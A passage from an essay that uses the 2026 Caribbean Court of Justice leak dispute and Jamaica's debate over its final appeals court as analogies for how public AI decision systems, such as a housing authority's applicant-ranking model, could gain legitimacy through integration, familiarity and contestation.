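In August 2026 a Trinidadian newspaper published leaked emails from the Caribbean court. Five of the court's six other judges had challenged how its president, Winston Anderson, ran it, according to Kaieteur News' *CCJ under pressure as judges’ leaked emails raise questions over independence* (2026). One of them, Peter Jamadar, described a "toxic" environment and an attempt to influence colleagues' opinions in the extradition case of Guyana's opposition leader. Another, Chile Eboe-Osuji, alleged that Anderson had tried to announce a decision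 in that case although most of the judges opposed doing so.

Anderson denied this in a statement that the CCJ (2026) published on 14 August. He wrote that all seven judges had agreed on the result of the extradition case and that arguing about the reasoning was normal. He also denied choosing panels to get particular results. He said he had taken one judge off a panel because that judge had twice come to court in his traditional national dress and would not promise to stop. Anderson accepted that he might have handled the matter too strongly, and said that in future every judge would sit on every panel unless excused.

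The court was created so that Caribbean people could judge for themselves, but they disagreed about what a Caribbean judge should wear. This raised the question of who decides what is local. Anderson thought that letting each judge interpret "national dress" was at odds with the idea of a Caribbean court, and that the people of the region should settle what the phrase means.

The dispute grew in the autumn. Dominican Republic Post's *CCJ Crisis Deepens* (2026) reports that Jamadar accused Anderson of abusing his power in the investigation of the leak, and that lawyers in the extradition case wanted Anderson to withdraw from it. The appointments commission, which also handles discipline, announced an independent review. The court's president chairs that commission under the treaty that created the court, so this safeguard is most awkward when the complaint is about the president.

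All this affected how people saw the court, though none of it shows that the court decided a case wrongly. The Gleaner's *The CCJ mustn’t flounder* (2026) warned of an "immediate reputational crisis". Two months later, The Gleaner's *Who has it in for the CCJ?* (2026) remarked that a conspiracy theorist might suspect somebody of trying to destroy the court from within. In The Gleaner's *CCJ leaks won’t sway PNP* (2026), Jamaica's opposition leader, Mark Golding, took the emails as evidence that the judges felt free to disagree with their president. Barnett, once the commission's deputy chairman, saw smoke "without any true fire" but expected the court's opponents to exploit the episode.

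Distance may have spared the Privy Council this kind of damage. Quarrels among judges in London seldom make the news in Kingston, and for most of its history the court did not publish dissents. A lawyer quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Samuels says there’s greater mistrust among British people*, cited survey evidence that Britons distrust their judges more than Jamaicans distrust theirs. If that is right, people may trust a distant decision-maker partly because they know less about it. A locally built model would face the same disadvantage as a local court, since reporters there would know its engineers and its budget, and could find out about any favouritism in its contracts.

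### Jamaica's choice

Jamaica's politicians agree that the country should become a republic, and neither main party now argues for keeping its appeals at the Privy Council in London permanently. They disagree about where the appeals should go. Barnett sets out four options: let the existing Court of Appeal have the last word (which hardly anyone supports), create a new Jamaican court above it, keep the Privy Council, or join the Caribbean Court of Justice.

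The opposition insists on the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ), and Golding sees no alternative to it, according to the Jamaica Observer's *There is no alternative to the CCJ, says Golding* (2026). The government wants a court of Jamaican design, "not external", according to the Jamaica Observer's report on the justice minister, Delroy Chuck. Chuck regards the CCJ, which sits in Trinidad, as external even though Jamaica helped to found it.

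Yet he doesn't seem to mind judges from elsewhere. He told parliament that five Caribbean judges could sit on the new court, but that "it must be a Jamaican final court" (*Chuck, CCJ and Sir Shridath*, The Gleaner, 2026). He objects to a final court that Jamaica doesn't own. Someone who applied the same view to AI would accept a foreign base model that Jamaicans controlled and instructed, and might reject a Caribbean model that they shared with a dozen other countries.

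The disagreement has kept the Privy Council in place. The Gleaner explains that a bill to abolish the appeal needs only an ordinary majority, but a new court above the Court of Appeal needs two-thirds of both houses, which requires the vote of at least one opposition senator. The opposition won't support a republic without the Caribbean court. The Rio Times' *Jamaica Justice Minister Says the Final Court Should Be Jamaican, Not Caribbean* (2026) notes that the Privy Council remains the final court for now, and Barnett complains that nobody has shown whether a purely Jamaican court is feasible. A housing authority could get stuck in the same way, renewing its foreign supplier's contract each year while councillors argue over which local model should replace it.

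### Abiri's three principles and the housing list

Abiri offers a way to judge such arrangements without first settling how local the decider is. Public acceptance of AI, on this view, depends on three principles:

- **Integration:** institutions that people already treat as authoritative should make the rules.
- **Familiarity:** people should be able to find the rules, understand them and foresee roughly how they will work.
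- **Contestation:** anyone affected should be able to get a prompt, impartial second look that can change the result.

For integration, the housing authority needs more than a good prompt. If a contractor writes "count any relative whom the applicant supports" into the model's instructions, the rule may be excellent, but no recognised institution made it. The elected council should adopt the definition in public, give its reasons, set a date for reviewing it and respond to residents who ask for a change. Abiri would extend public rule-making to the model's supplier. National or municipal bodies could write the general rules for a widely used model, and each community could add its own. No developer has given public bodies that power over its main models, and a small town could hardly demand it.

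The authority could meet the familiarity condition by explaining, on a plain-language page and perhaps in a local radio programme, who counts as a dependant and what the model does with the answer. Our applicant could then see that supporting her cousin counts. For cases the rule doesn't cover, such as a relative who minds the child, the page should tell her that a person, not the model, will decide. The authority should also keep a public log of changes, including new versions of the model.

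Contesting a decision takes more than an address for appeals. Abiri wants short published deadlines and a reviewer with a guaranteed right to see the material behind the decision. The authority would therefore need the right to show the reviewer the model's instructions and test results. Silence shouldn't count as a refusal. The authority should also publish the results of appeals and any rule changes they lead to. If thirty households won appeals about relatives who mind children, the council would have good reason to amend the definition before the next list.

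A foreign-trained model could pass all three tests if the authority did this work, and a locally built one could fail them all. The principles cover much of the accountability claim, and integration also meets part of the membership claim. The principles cover less of the competence claim, so the authority would still have to check how often the model was right.

These principles are also ways to win acceptance, which doesn't give anyone a right to decide. Abiri warns that procedures can become theatre, with appeals that never change anything. Even sincere procedures can produce an unjust rule. The council could vote in public, after a fair debate, that cousins from an unpopular clan don't count. It could explain the rule clearly on the radio and hear every appeal within a fortnight, and those families would still be at the bottom of the list.
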